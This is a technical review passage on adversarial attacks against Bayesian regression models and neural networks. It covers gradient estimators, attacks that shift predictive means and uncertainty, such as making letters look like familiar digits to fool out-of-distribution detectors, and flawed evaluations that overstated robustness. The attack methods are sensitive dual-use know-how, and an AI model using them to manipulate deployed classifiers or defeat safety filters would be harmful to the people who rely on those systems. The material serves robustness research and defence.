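The log-derivative formula gives the correct gradient on average, but estimates from single draws vary a lot. In the regression with noise variance 1 and a predictive mean of 3, their standard deviation is about 3.3 times the gradient. The attacker needs to average roughly 1,100 draws to reduce the standard error to 10% of the gradient.

Subtracting a constant from g before multiplying by ∇log p reduces the noise. Mohamed and colleagues show that this leaves the average unchanged, because ∇log p has an average of zero. If the constant is the predictive mean, the attacker in this example needs only about 200 draws. Arce and colleagues' proposed algorithm omits this step, though they point to a better method for models with normal noise.

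The attacker can estimate the gradient with the reparameterisation trick, which writes the outcome as y = x′·β + σz, where z is a standard normal variable that doesn't depend on the input. The derivative of y with respect to x′ is then β, so the outcome noise doesn't affect the gradient, and the only variation left comes from the posterior's narrow spread. With 700 training records, a single draw gives each entry of the gradient to within about 4%.

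*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) compared the two approaches on models that forecast time series. Both produced working attacks, but reparameterisation was crucial for attacks that changed the input only slightly.

Reparameterisation requires a g that is differentiable in the outcome y. It doesn't work for the probability that y exceeds 3, because that g jumps from 0 to 1 at y = 3 and is flat everywhere else. The log-derivative formula still works there because it never differentiates g. For a classifier, the attacker can avoid sampling outcomes by summing over the classes for each draw of the parameters.

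### Why the attacker needs two separate samples

The gradient of J is a product of two expectations, G(x′) − G* and ∇G(x′). Estimating both from the same draws would save work, but the errors in the two estimates would be correlated, and their covariance would bias the gradient estimate.

The regression shows the effect. Suppose the attacker uses the log-derivative formula and the same N draws for both factors. When the outcomes in the sample happen to be high, they raise the estimate of G and tend to raise the estimated size of its gradient too. If M is the predictive mean at the current input, and the small posterior variance is ignored, the estimate of ∇J averages

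2 (M − G* + M/N) β

This is zero when M = G*/(1 + 1/N), so the search settles short of the target. For a target of 3, it settles at 1.5 with one draw per step, about 2.73 with ten, and about 2.97 with a hundred. When each factor uses a separate sample, the covariance is zero and the search settles at 3.

Other fields have the same problem. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2020) call it "double sampling" in *Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation*, where they estimate long-run properties of random processes from a fixed set of data. They rewrite their objective so that they don't need two samples. Naveiro and colleagues keep the two samples in their poisoning attack. They use half of their posterior draws to measure the gap between the current posterior and the target, and the other half to find how the weights on the training records affect that gap.

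Two samples are enough only because J is a squared distance, whose derivative is proportional to G(x′) − G*. If the attacker minimised the fourth power of the distance, the derivative would contain the cube of that difference, and cubing a noisy estimate introduces bias. *Optimal Momentum Methods for Stochastic Multilevel Compositional Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that multiplying estimated gradients through nested expectations gives a biased result. The attacker can use the square because the input that minimises it also minimises the distance.

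### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper by Arce and colleagues puts these pieces together. The attacker chooses a step size η and a number of steps T, and starts from the original input x. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw N sets of parameters from the posterior and one outcome for each from the likelihood at the current x′. Average g over these draws to estimate G(x′).
2. Draw M new sets of parameters and outcomes. Average ∇g + g ∇log p over them to estimate ∇G(x′).
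3. Subtract G* from the estimate of G(x′), and multiply the result by 2 and by the estimate of ∇G(x′).
4. Move x′ by η times this product in the opposite direction, so that J falls.
5. If x′ is now outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point.

This is projected gradient descent with a noisy gradient, except that the steps shrink as the prediction nears the target instead of keeping a fixed length. They shrink because the gap G(x′) − G* multiplies the gradient. The attacker can therefore stop at a chosen value without overshooting much.

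Each step uses N + M posterior draws. Getting them takes little computation if the defender uses variational inference or has stored draws that the attacker can reuse, but a lot if the attacker has to run a Markov chain for new draws at every step.

Even with an unbiased gradient, the search may not find the best attack. In the linear regression, J is a bowl-shaped function of x′, so the search will approach the minimum if the step size shrinks suitably. In a neural network, J can have several local minima, and the search may end at a poor one.

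Arce and colleagues tested the method on the two-input regression, where they could calculate the right answer. Their gradient estimates were centred on the exact values, and the attacks closely matched the closed-form solution for budgets from 0 to 0.5.

### Results on real regressions

They then attacked linear regressions fitted to three public datasets:

- wine: 4,898 white wines with 11 physical and chemical measurements, to predict a quality score
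- energy: 768 buildings with 8 features, to predict heating load
- housing: 20,640 records on Californian districts with 8 features, to predict the median house value

In each case the noise variance was unknown and had its own prior. The target was twice the average outcome in the training data, and the budget was measured in L2 distance. The table gives the root mean squared distance between the predictive mean and the target on test records.

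| Dataset | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

With the larger budget, the attacks closed about 77% of the distance on the wine data, 41% on the energy data and 99% on the housing data. These figures fit the closed-form solution well, since in a linear model the distance should fall by ‖μ_n‖₂ per unit of budget until it reaches zero. On the wine data it falls by a little over 9 per unit at both budgets, and on the energy data by about 5. On the housing data it falls by about 9.5 per unit at first, so a budget of about 0.24 should be enough to close the distance for a typical district. The remaining distance of 0.025 at ε = 0.5 is probably noise in the search.

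The attacks also made the predictions much less accurate. At ε = 0.5, the root mean squared error against the true outcomes rose from 0.90 to 4.75 on the wine data and from 0.80 to 2.90 on the energy data. On the housing data it rose from 0.80 to 2.31 at ε = 0.2, but only to 2.37 at ε = 0.5, because most predictions had already reached the target.

### Inflating the value of a wine

In the winery example, Arce and colleagues tested the method on a Bayesian neural network, for which the attacker has no exact solution. The network predicts wine quality from the same 11 measurements and has one hidden layer of three neurons. They sampled from its posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

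In the wine example, a bottle with quality score y is worth exp(y²/100) minus its production cost, so a small gain in quality adds more value to a good wine than to a poor one. With honest measurements, the rating agency's model gives an expected value of about 1.4. The winery wants to raise this to 3 by altering the measurements it reports, within an L2 budget ε. Algorithm 1 reaches the target at ε = 0.5.

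For comparison, Arce and colleagues used a one-step attack based on the fast gradient sign method. It needed a larger ε to reach the target and was less stable. As described, it could also change the inputs more at the same ε, because moving 11 inputs by ε each gives an L2 change of about 3.3ε. Taking many small steps therefore probably helps more than the comparison shows.

The winery might have trouble making this attack work, however. The scores in the data run from 3 to 8, and a score of 8 is worth only exp(0.64), or about 1.9, before costs. The expected value can reach 3 only if the network assigns substantial probability to scores above 8. The network can do this because its normal likelihood puts no upper limit on scores, but an agency could block the attack by capping scores at 8.

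The altered measurements could also expose the winery. Arce and colleagues print one wine's measurements and the changes the attack makes to them at ε = 0.3. The original values all lie between 0 and 0.5 and have a combined L2 length of about 0.75, so even this smaller budget is 40% of the length. The L2 attack changes all 11 measurements and lowers one of them from 0.006 to −0.127. If the inputs are scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in the data, which seems likely from the printed numbers, the winery would be declaring a value lower than that of any wine in the dataset, and a simple range check would catch it.

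With an L1 budget of the same size, the attack changes only six of the measurements and uses more than half of the budget on one. In a linear model, it would have put the whole budget on the input with the largest coefficient, but in a network the most useful input can change during the attack. Arce and colleagues suggest that defenders use such attacks to find the most influential measurements and protect those first. In the winery's case, the agency could take those measurements itself.

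## How does a fully informed attacker change the model's stated uncertainty?

To control the model's stated uncertainty as well as its predictive mean, an attacker can choose a whole target distribution, p_A(y), and search for the input whose predictive distribution is closest to it. Targeting only the mean gives the attacker no control over the rest of the distribution. In the regression example, the target might be a normal distribution with the original mean and four times the original variance, so the user would see the same forecast with error bars twice as wide.

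### Measuring the distance to the target

Arce and colleagues measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = E[log p_A(y) − log p(y | x′, D)]

For each outcome drawn from the target, the attacker divides its probability under the target by its probability under the defender's model and takes the logarithm. The expectation is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is large when the model gives very little probability to outcomes that are common under the target.

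If both distributions are normal, the divergence has a formula. Let m and v be the predictive mean and variance at x′, and m_A and v_A those of the target:

KL = ½ log(v/v_A) + (v_A + (m_A − m)²)/(2v) − ½

When the means are equal, the divergence is about 0.81 if the model's variance is 1 and the target's is 4. Swapping the variances lowers it to about 0.32, because the model's wider distribution still covers the outcomes likely under the target.

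### The gradient and its bias

The target doesn't depend on x′, so the attacker can ignore log p_A(y) and minimise the average of −log p(y | x′, D). The gradient of a logarithm is ∇p/p, and the predictive probability p(y | x′, D) is itself an average over the posterior. Together these give Proposition 2 in the paper by Arce and colleagues:

∇KL = −E_y[ E_θ[∇p(y | x′, θ)] / E_θ[p(y | x′, θ)] ]

The outer expectation is over outcomes drawn from the target, and the two inner expectations are over parameters drawn from the posterior. As with Proposition 1, the attacker must be able to swap differentiation and integration.

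The obvious estimate replaces both inner expectations with averages over M posterior draws. The ratio of these averages is biased, even though each average is correct in expectation. For example, if an estimated denominator is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its mean is 1, but the mean of its reciprocal is about 1.33 instead of 1.

In the regression, this bias can make the attacker lower the predictive variance instead of raising it towards the target of 4. With M = 1, the ratio becomes ∇log p(y | x′, θ), so the attacker minimises the average divergence from the target to each plausible model separately. Each model has a variance of 1 at every input, so none can match the target's variance. Disagreement between the models widens the combined prediction but worsens the average fit, so the search moves towards inputs where the models agree and the predictive variance is lower.

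The error shrinks as the number of draws, M, grows. Let s be the epistemic variance x′ᵀΛ_n⁻¹x′. Suppose s is small, the mean is on target, and the target variance is 4. The divergence then changes by −1.5 per unit of s. With M draws, the estimated change averages −1.5 + 2/M, which is +0.5 for one draw, −0.5 for two and −1.3 for ten.

*Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same kind of ratio in a different problem, choosing the experiment expected to reveal most about an unknown quantity. In the paper's simple test, the search moved in the wrong direction with one draw and stayed close to its starting point with two. With larger fixed samples, it improved at first but then settled away from the optimum.

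### Removing the bias

Arce and colleagues borrow the solution of Goda and colleagues, which is called multilevel Monte Carlo. Let g_M be the negative of the ratio estimated from M draws, and let the sample size double at each level, so that M_ℓ = M₀ · 2^ℓ. The estimate becomes exact as M grows, so the true gradient is the crude estimate plus all the corrections that come from doubling the sample:

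E[g] = E[g at level 0] + E[g at level 1 − g at level 0] + E[g at level 2 − g at level 1] + …

This is a telescoping sum, in which each term cancels part of the one before. Nobody can compute infinitely many corrections, so the attacker picks one at random and scales it up to stand for the rest. Each step of Algorithm 2 goes as follows:

1. Draw an outcome y from the target.
2. Draw a level ℓ with probability ω_ℓ, proportional to 2^(−τℓ), so that high levels are rare.
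3. Draw M_ℓ sets of parameters from the posterior and compute the ratio estimate from all of them.
4. If ℓ is above 0, split the draws into two halves, compute the estimate from each half, and subtract the average of the two from the full estimate.
5. Divide the result by ω_ℓ. A level chosen 8% of the time then counts 12.5 times as much, and each correction has the right weight on average.
6. Move x′ against this gradient, and project it back into the budget if necessary.

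The attacker can also draw several levels in a step and average the results.

The halves in step 4 are called antithetic. The numerator and denominator for the full sample are exactly the averages of those for the two halves, so most of the random error cancels in the subtraction. The remainder comes from the curvature of the ratio. If the attacker instead subtracted only one half's estimate, the corrections would shrink too slowly.

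Level ℓ is chosen with probability ω_ℓ ∝ 2^(−τℓ) and takes twice as many draws as the level before it, so the expected number of draws is finite only if τ > 1. Dividing by a small ω_ℓ also magnifies rare corrections, so if their mean square falls like 2^(−βℓ), the variance is finite when τ < β. Goda and colleagues prove that β = min(u, 4)/2 for the antithetic version if the gradient of the log-likelihood is bounded and the likelihood for one parameter draw, divided by the average likelihood, has a finite u-th moment for some u > 2. They conjecture that β is at most 1 without the antithetic halves, which would leave no usable τ.

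With τ = 1.5, the attacker uses level 0 about 65% of the time, level 1 about 23% and level 2 about 8%. The expected number of draws for one level is

M₀ (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1))) ≈ 2.2 M₀

The cost varies a lot from step to step, and about one step in 33,000 needs at least 1,024 times the base sample.

The proof doesn't cover the regression, because the gradient of its log-likelihood, (y − x′·β)β/σ², has no upper limit. Arce and colleagues chose τ by trial, and their estimates for the regression were centred on the exact gradient, so the method seems to work there without the guarantee.

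Many attackers won't need the correction. If the defender averages over a stored set of draws, an attacker who has the set can compute both averages exactly. If new draws take little compute, as with variational inference, 100 draws bring the regression slope to within about 1.3% of its true value. The correction is most useful when each draw takes a lot of compute.

### How far the variance can move

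A good gradient can't help an attacker whose target is out of reach. In the regression, only the epistemic part of the predictive variance depends on x′. If the posterior has about the same precision λ in every direction, raising the variance to v needs an input of length

√(λ(v − σ²))

For v = 4 and σ² = 1, this gives the lengths mentioned earlier, about 46 after 700 observations (λ = 701) and about 5.7 after 10 (λ = 11).

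Even with ten records, a realistic budget is far too small to reach the target variance of 4.1. Arce and colleagues attacked the input (0.43, 0.33) with an L2 budget of 2. If λ is 11, the attacker can raise the variance from 1.03 to about 1.59. With 700 records, the same budget would raise it to only 1.009. The attacker can raise the variance without changing the mean by moving the input along the direction (2, 1), which leaves −x₀ + 2x₁ the same.

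The variance also cannot fall below σ² = 1, so an attacker gains little by making the model more confident about a typical input. The attacker can gain more on inputs far from the data. With ten training records, the variance at a distance of 5.7 from the origin is 4. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can reduce it to about 2.3, which makes the model look much more reliable than it should.

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) define an input's uncertainty span as the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach from that input. The span for the variance at (0.43, 0.33), with a budget of 2, is 1 to 1.59 with ten records and 1 to 1.009 with 700. A poisoning attacker changes the posterior itself, and Carreau and colleagues designed attacks that raise or lower the uncertainty about a chosen coefficient.

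### Correlated inputs

A large dataset gives less protection when the inputs are strongly correlated. If floor area and number of rooms nearly always rise together in a set of house sales, the data will include many large houses with many rooms but few large houses with few rooms. An attacker who reports a large house with few rooms can make the model uncertain with much smaller changes to either number than would be needed if the inputs were weakly correlated.

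For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the posterior precision is lowest in the direction where one input rises and the other falls. With n records and a prior precision of 1, the precision in that direction is about 1 + n(1 − ρ). The table gives the distance needed to reach a predictive variance of 4 with 700 records.

| Correlation | Lowest precision | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
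| 0 | 701 | 46 |
| 0.9 | 71 | 14.6 |
| 0.98 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Moving in this direction usually changes the mean too. With coefficients of −1 and 2, a move of 6.7 units shifts the mean by about 14. When the correlation is 0.98, an attacker who keeps the mean fixed has to move about 20 units, still less than half of 46. A model with more inputs has more directions that leave the mean unchanged.

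Arce and colleagues tested this with 1,000 records and a correlation of about 0.98. They report that an attack with a budget of ε = 2 raised the variance and shifted the mean, while an attack with the same budget achieved nothing when the inputs were uncorrelated. The principle is sound, but their variance formula allows only a small effect in this test. Their inputs vary more than those in the table, and the precision is about 95 even in the weakest direction. A budget of 2 can therefore raise the variance by only about 5%.

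They suggest reducing collinearity as a defence. Checking how well an input fits the correlations in the data would also help. At a correlation of 0.98, the data have a standard deviation of only 0.14 in the weak direction, so an input 6.7 units from the mean in that direction is about 47 standard deviations away. Checking each value separately is a weaker test, because each is only about 4.7 standard deviations from its own mean. At a correlation of 0.999, the attack needs values only about 1.6 standard deviations from their means, so separate checks would probably miss it.

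### The tests on real regressions

Arce and colleagues also ran the distribution attack on the wine, energy and housing regressions. The target had twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table gives the average divergence from the target.

| Dataset | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
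| Housing | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

They take these results as further evidence that the attacks can manipulate predictive uncertainty, but the falls in divergence could come almost entirely from changes in the mean. An attack that matched the target's mean and left the variance unchanged would still have a divergence of about 0.81. The housing attack levels off at 0.82, as expected if it moved the mean and hardly changed the variance. The other two attacks end far above 0.81, which a remaining gap in the mean is enough to explain. With hundreds or thousands of training records, a linear model has little epistemic uncertainty for an attacker to exploit.

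The evidence was clearer for the neural network that predicts wine quality. With the same kind of target and a budget of 0.7, the attack noticeably raised both the mean and the variance. The probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. This network's noise variance doesn't depend on the input, so the extra variance must come from disagreement between plausible networks. Networks that agree on the training data can disagree sharply a short distance away, so distance from the data may be a weaker limit than it is for a linear model.

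### Making letters look like digits

A classifier has no fixed noise variance to limit the attacker, and the attacker's objective is simple because the classes are few enough to sum over. If the target distribution is uniform, the attacker minimises the average of −log p over the classes, and if it puts all the probability on one class, the attacker minimises −log p for that class.

Arce and colleagues used both targets against their small Bayesian network for handwritten digits. The defender uses entropy to recognise unfamiliar images. Before the attack, entropy was low for MNIST test digits and high for notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. Both the distribution attack and Algorithm 1 raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters.

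An L2 budget of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels, nearly removed the gap between the two sets. When the defender kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell sharply no matter how many it kept, because letters now passed the filter along with digits. The distribution attack did better than Algorithm 1 on the digits and about equally well on the letters.

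Both attacks raised entropy more easily than they lowered it, probably because there are two ways to raise it. The averaged prediction has high entropy if the networks are individually unsure or if they are sure of different classes. It has low entropy only if nearly every plausible network gives nearly all its probability to the same class. Ledda and colleagues also point out that entropy increases as an input approaches a decision boundary. A familiar digit only has to move part of the way towards another class to look uncertain. However, an even split between two classes gives an entropy of only 0.69, while the maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

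The network in this experiment had only ten neurons in each hidden layer, so the result might not hold for larger ones. Feng and colleagues trained larger Bayesian networks on digits and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar half of the test set. The attacker changed only the clothing images, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. The L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, about 17 times the budget in the letters experiment.

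Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the images the defender accepts, averaged over all rejection rates. Rejecting images at random would give 50%, and the worst possible score was 12.5%. Before the attack, every method scored about 84%. Afterwards, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47%, and the three approximations that need less computation scored between 15% and 20%. Rejecting the most uncertain images was now worse than rejecting at random, because the defender was rejecting digits and accepting clothes.

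An attacker who raises the entropy of digits and lowers that of letters must know which images are which. This is a mild assumption if the attacker submits the images, but a stronger one if the attacker alters images passing through a system.

### Other attacks on uncertainty

The attack by Galil and El-Yaniv requires the attacker to know the correct label of every image. It takes one gradient-sign step, which lowers the model's confidence if its answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. If the step would change the predicted label, the attacker halves it and tries again. On one ImageNet classifier, with a pixel budget of 0.005, the average error rate among accepted answers rose from about 7% to 55%, while overall accuracy stayed at 77.67%. Almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong after the attack.

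They attacked classifiers and only suggested how the method might work for regression, by treating the variance across a model's outputs as its uncertainty. The distribution attack doesn't need correct labels and works for both regression and classification, but it doesn't keep the predicted label fixed.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) keeps the label fixed and tests four goals: lowering confidence, raising it, making it as misleading as possible, and setting it at random. Ledda and colleagues argue that all such attacks combine raising and lowering uncertainty, so a defender can measure the uncertainty span once instead of testing each attack separately. They also argue that adversarial training (training a network on attacked inputs) narrows the span. Galil and El-Yaniv had found that it gave no significant protection against their attack. Both can be true, because an attacker with a narrow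 span may still rank wrong answers above right ones.

More recent work has mostly extended these attacks to other kinds of model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Ordinary gradient attacks on these networks often flip the label even when the changes are tiny, so an attacker who wants to change only the confidence needs a more careful search. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) treats the two directions of the digits-and-letters experiment as the standard ways to attack a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

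Attackers can also lower a model's uncertainty without trying to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against three strong attacks designed only to cause wrong labels. On most of the 16 datasets, entropy fell along with accuracy, so the model became more confident as it made more mistakes. Feng and colleagues also found that 40-step attacks aimed only at accuracy defeated uncertainty-based rejection in Bayesian networks, though the weaker one-step attack did not.

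Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compute worst-case bounds on how far an attack of a given size can push a classifier's confidence from its real accuracy. *CalCErt* (2026) does this for medical images without retraining the model, and reports informative bounds across 11 classification tasks. These bounds cover average calibration over many images, so a doctor can't use them to determine whether an attacker has altered the confidence for one patient.

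## Does averaging over a posterior protect a model from an attacker who knows it?

Averaging over the posterior does not protect the predictive mean of the two-input regression. A neural network can behave differently because it has far more weights than the data can determine. Networks drawn from its posterior can have opposite gradients at the same input, and if these cancel in the average, an attacker has no gradient to follow.

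### The argument that gradients cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, turned this idea into a theorem. It concerns the data manifold, which is the set of inputs that the source of the data can produce. Images of handwritten digits, for example, fill only a thin part of the space of all 784-pixel images. According to the theorem, the gradient of the loss, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every point of the manifold if:

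- the network is infinitely wide
- the training data are unlimited
- training has fully converged, so every network in the posterior has zero loss on the whole manifold
- the defender averages over the exact posterior
- the prior is uninformative, for example uniform or a very wide normal distribution
- the manifold is smooth almost everywhere.

The proof has two steps. First, the loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, so it doesn't change along the manifold, and any gradient must point off it, where there are no data. Second, for every network with an off-manifold gradient v, another network fits the data equally well and has gradient −v. An uninformative prior gives both the same posterior weight, so their gradients cancel in the posterior average.

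For example, suppose the regression's inputs x₀ and x₁ were equal in all 700 training records, so that they lay on a line. The data would then determine only the sum of the two coefficients. The slope at right angles to the line would keep its prior distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Individual posterior draws would slope up or down in that direction, but their average would be flat, so an attacker couldn't change the predictive mean by moving an input that way. If the defender fitted an ordinary regression by gradient descent from random starting coefficients, the model would keep its initial slope in that direction, and an attacker could use it to change the prediction.

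Even here, the protection requires a prior centred on zero. With a prior mean of (0, 1), the average slope off the line has size 0.71. The protection also doesn't cover the predictive variance, which rises from 1 to 4 when an input moves 1.73 units off the line.

An attacker can also move along the line, where the predictive mean still has a slope of 0.71. The theorem doesn't exclude this because its loss is defined against the true outcome at the altered input. A winery that reports the measurements of a better wine stays on the manifold and gets that wine's rating.

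### Gaps in the argument

The 2020 proof shows that each network has an opposite partner, but their slopes cancel only if the two are equally common. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, the same six researchers (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) say that the earlier result led to a conjecture, and they prove a version of that conjecture. They consider infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors centred on zero, and assume that the manifold is flat, like the line in the regression. The off-manifold slope of the average output is then exactly zero for any amount of data. They expect the result to hold approximately on curved manifolds. This matters for images because blending two digits usually doesn't produce a digit, so the manifold isn't flat.

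A zero gradient at one point doesn't rule out harm from a larger move. Suppose two equally likely posterior draws have losses x² + x and x² − x. Their slopes at 0 are 1 and −1, so the average slope is zero. But the average loss is x², so moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the average loss from 0 to 1. A gradient attack that starts exactly at 0 doesn't move. One that starts at a random nearby point such as 0.1, where the slope is 0.2, moves away from 0 until it reaches the largest perturbation allowed. Carbone and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "any gradient-based attack will be ineffective", which is too strong for projected gradient descent with random starts.

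Real networks only approximate the premises. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients must cancel almost perfectly to stop the fast gradient sign method, which takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is. They also say there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit. The approximate posterior is a particular problem because variational inference often makes it too narrow, and the cancellation depends on a wide spread in the directions without data.

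The effect exists on a small scale. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on data from a line in two dimensions. The average slope in the direction off the line was 0.12 with ordinary training and between 0.01 and 0.05 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, depending on the assumed noise.

### The early experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested larger networks on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing images. They attacked 500 images with an L∞ budget of 0.1, using 250 posterior draws to estimate each gradient. The network trained on digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 96% correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 97% under 15 steps of projected gradient descent. When they instead raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 at random, its accuracy was only 85%.

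They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished and the network was protected. But the randomly altered images were also within the attacker's budget, so the gradient attacks had missed damaging inputs that are easy to find by chance. The 97% is therefore better evidence that the attack was weak than that the network was robust.

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked for those inputs without gradients. Their most successful method was a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of random changes within the budget and scores each by how much it raises the loss. It then compares random pairs, keeps the higher-scoring change from each, combines the ones it kept, alters some at random and repeats.

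One study tested five inference methods, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 for images of digits and 0.05 for images of clothing. Against networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than projected gradient descent on digits and up to 30% more effective on clothing. Projected gradient descent worked much better against cruder approximations of the posterior. On digits, it left accuracy at about 95% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but about 10% for SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited during ordinary training.

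Yuan and colleagues concluded that gradients can mislead an attacker of a Bayesian network, but their projected gradient descent took only five steps, which makes it a weak attack. They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions and attacked the copy. On the digit networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, this worked considerably better than attacking the original directly, so the direct attack was missing useful directions.

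Bortolussi and colleagues later reported that Bayesian neural networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. On digit images with a perturbation budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent failed on 86% of images for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% for those trained with variational inference and 33% for those trained ordinarily. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model at nearby inputs, was also less effective against the Bayesian networks. The ZOO result is weaker support than it seems, because differences between nearby queries also disappear when the loss is numerically flat.

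### Attacks that are white-box in name only

An evaluator with complete access to a model can still compute a weak attack. Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind four papers that claimed Bayesian networks were robust, including those by Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues, and found mistakes in all four.

One mistake was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose there are two classes, and three networks drawn from the posterior give the true class probabilities of 80%, 80% and 1%. The average is 54%, so the model is still right, and the attacker should try to lower the first two probabilities. If the networks' scores are equally sensitive to the input, averaging the losses gives the third network about five times the weight of either of the others, although it is already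 wrong. The loss of the averaged prediction gives it about one-sixteenth of the weight of either.

Another mistake was to apply the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically, but a Bayesian network's averaged output already consists of probabilities. If that output gives one of ten classes a probability of 100%, a second softmax lowers it to 23% and raises each of the others to 8.5%, which weakens the attack.

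Gradients can also vanish because of rounding. If one class's score exceeds the others by more than about 104, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, and the computed gradient is then zero. Feng and colleagues found very large scores in the networks of Carbone and colleagues. They divided the scores by 100 to compute the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

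Attacking a single draw can also give a weak result. In the regression with all inputs on a line, a draw with an off-line slope of 1 sends most of the attacker's move off the line, where it doesn't affect the mean prediction, so the attacker gets only 58% of the possible shift. With ten draws, the typical error in the off-line slope falls to about 0.32, and the attacker gets about 91%. An image has hundreds of such directions, so an attacker may need many more draws.

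Feng and colleagues found that a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues used an attack based on a single posterior draw. The attack also used a step size of at least 10,000, which sent every step to a corner of the region allowed by the perturbation budget. Correcting both problems reduced accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.16 from 11% to 4%.

*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank and colleagues, 2020) proposes a shortcut that takes less computation, which is to attack a single network whose weights are the posterior means. This can work well if the posterior is narrow, but that network's predictions aren't always close to the average prediction over the posterior. For example, the one-neuron network v·tanh(wx) gives the same output for v = w = 1 as for v = w = −1, but averaging those weights gives v = w = 0, a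 network that outputs zero everywhere. A failed attack is therefore little evidence that the model is robust, although a successful one shows that it is vulnerable.

### What the corrected attacks found

After fixing the code, Feng and colleagues attacked the type of digit network that Carbone and colleagues had used, with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. They reported accuracy of 2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% with variational inference, compared with 97% and 94% originally. This comparison overstates the effect of the errors, because the new attack had a perturbation budget of 0.3 and the original had 0.1. Code by Wicker and colleagues, which had similar errors, allows a fairer comparison. It gave 40% accuracy for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on clothing images with a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

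They also trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction, drawing ten new samples from the posterior at each of 40 steps. The table gives the accuracy (%) of their four-layer convolutional networks. Monte Carlo dropout approximates a posterior by switching off random neurons at each prediction. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights.

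| Training method | Digits, no attack | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.3 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 5.4 |
| Variational inference | 99.2 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3 | 0.6 | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary training | 99.3 | 1.1 | 92.3 | 8.0 |

Every network did worse than random guessing, and the ordinary ones did slightly better than the Bayesian ones. These budgets are large enough to defeat almost any network without special training, so they could hide a small advantage for the Bayesian networks. Feng and colleagues therefore tried smaller budgets too. Accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage.

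Better inference did help detect attacks. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked digits and rejected each network's most uncertain predictions. Their attack used 40 steps to cause errors and 40 to lower uncertainty. Average accuracy on the accepted images was 60% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and between 18% and 27% for the approximations, while random rejection would give about 50%. On images of clothing, accuracy with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was only 41%.

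These experiments don't test the theorem, and Feng and colleagues don't dispute it. Their network had about 100,000 parameters, and their Markov chain was short, with 100 discarded draws and 100 kept, each taking 20 steps of size 0.001. Such a short chain may not have explored the weights that the data don't constrain, and the cancellation depends on those weights. The behaviour of a large network with a nearly exact posterior is still unknown, but few defenders would have the computing power to use one.

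### What a correct test does

Feng and colleagues' recommendations, together with the failures above, suggest the following procedure:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, using the defender's own inference method and enough draws that adding more doesn't strengthen the attack.
2. Apply softmax once, keep any dropout switched on, and fix normalisation layers so that they don't depend on the other images in the batch.
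3. Check the gradients at every step, and rescale the scores if the gradients vanish.
4. Use many small steps and several random starts, and compare the result with random noise of the same size.
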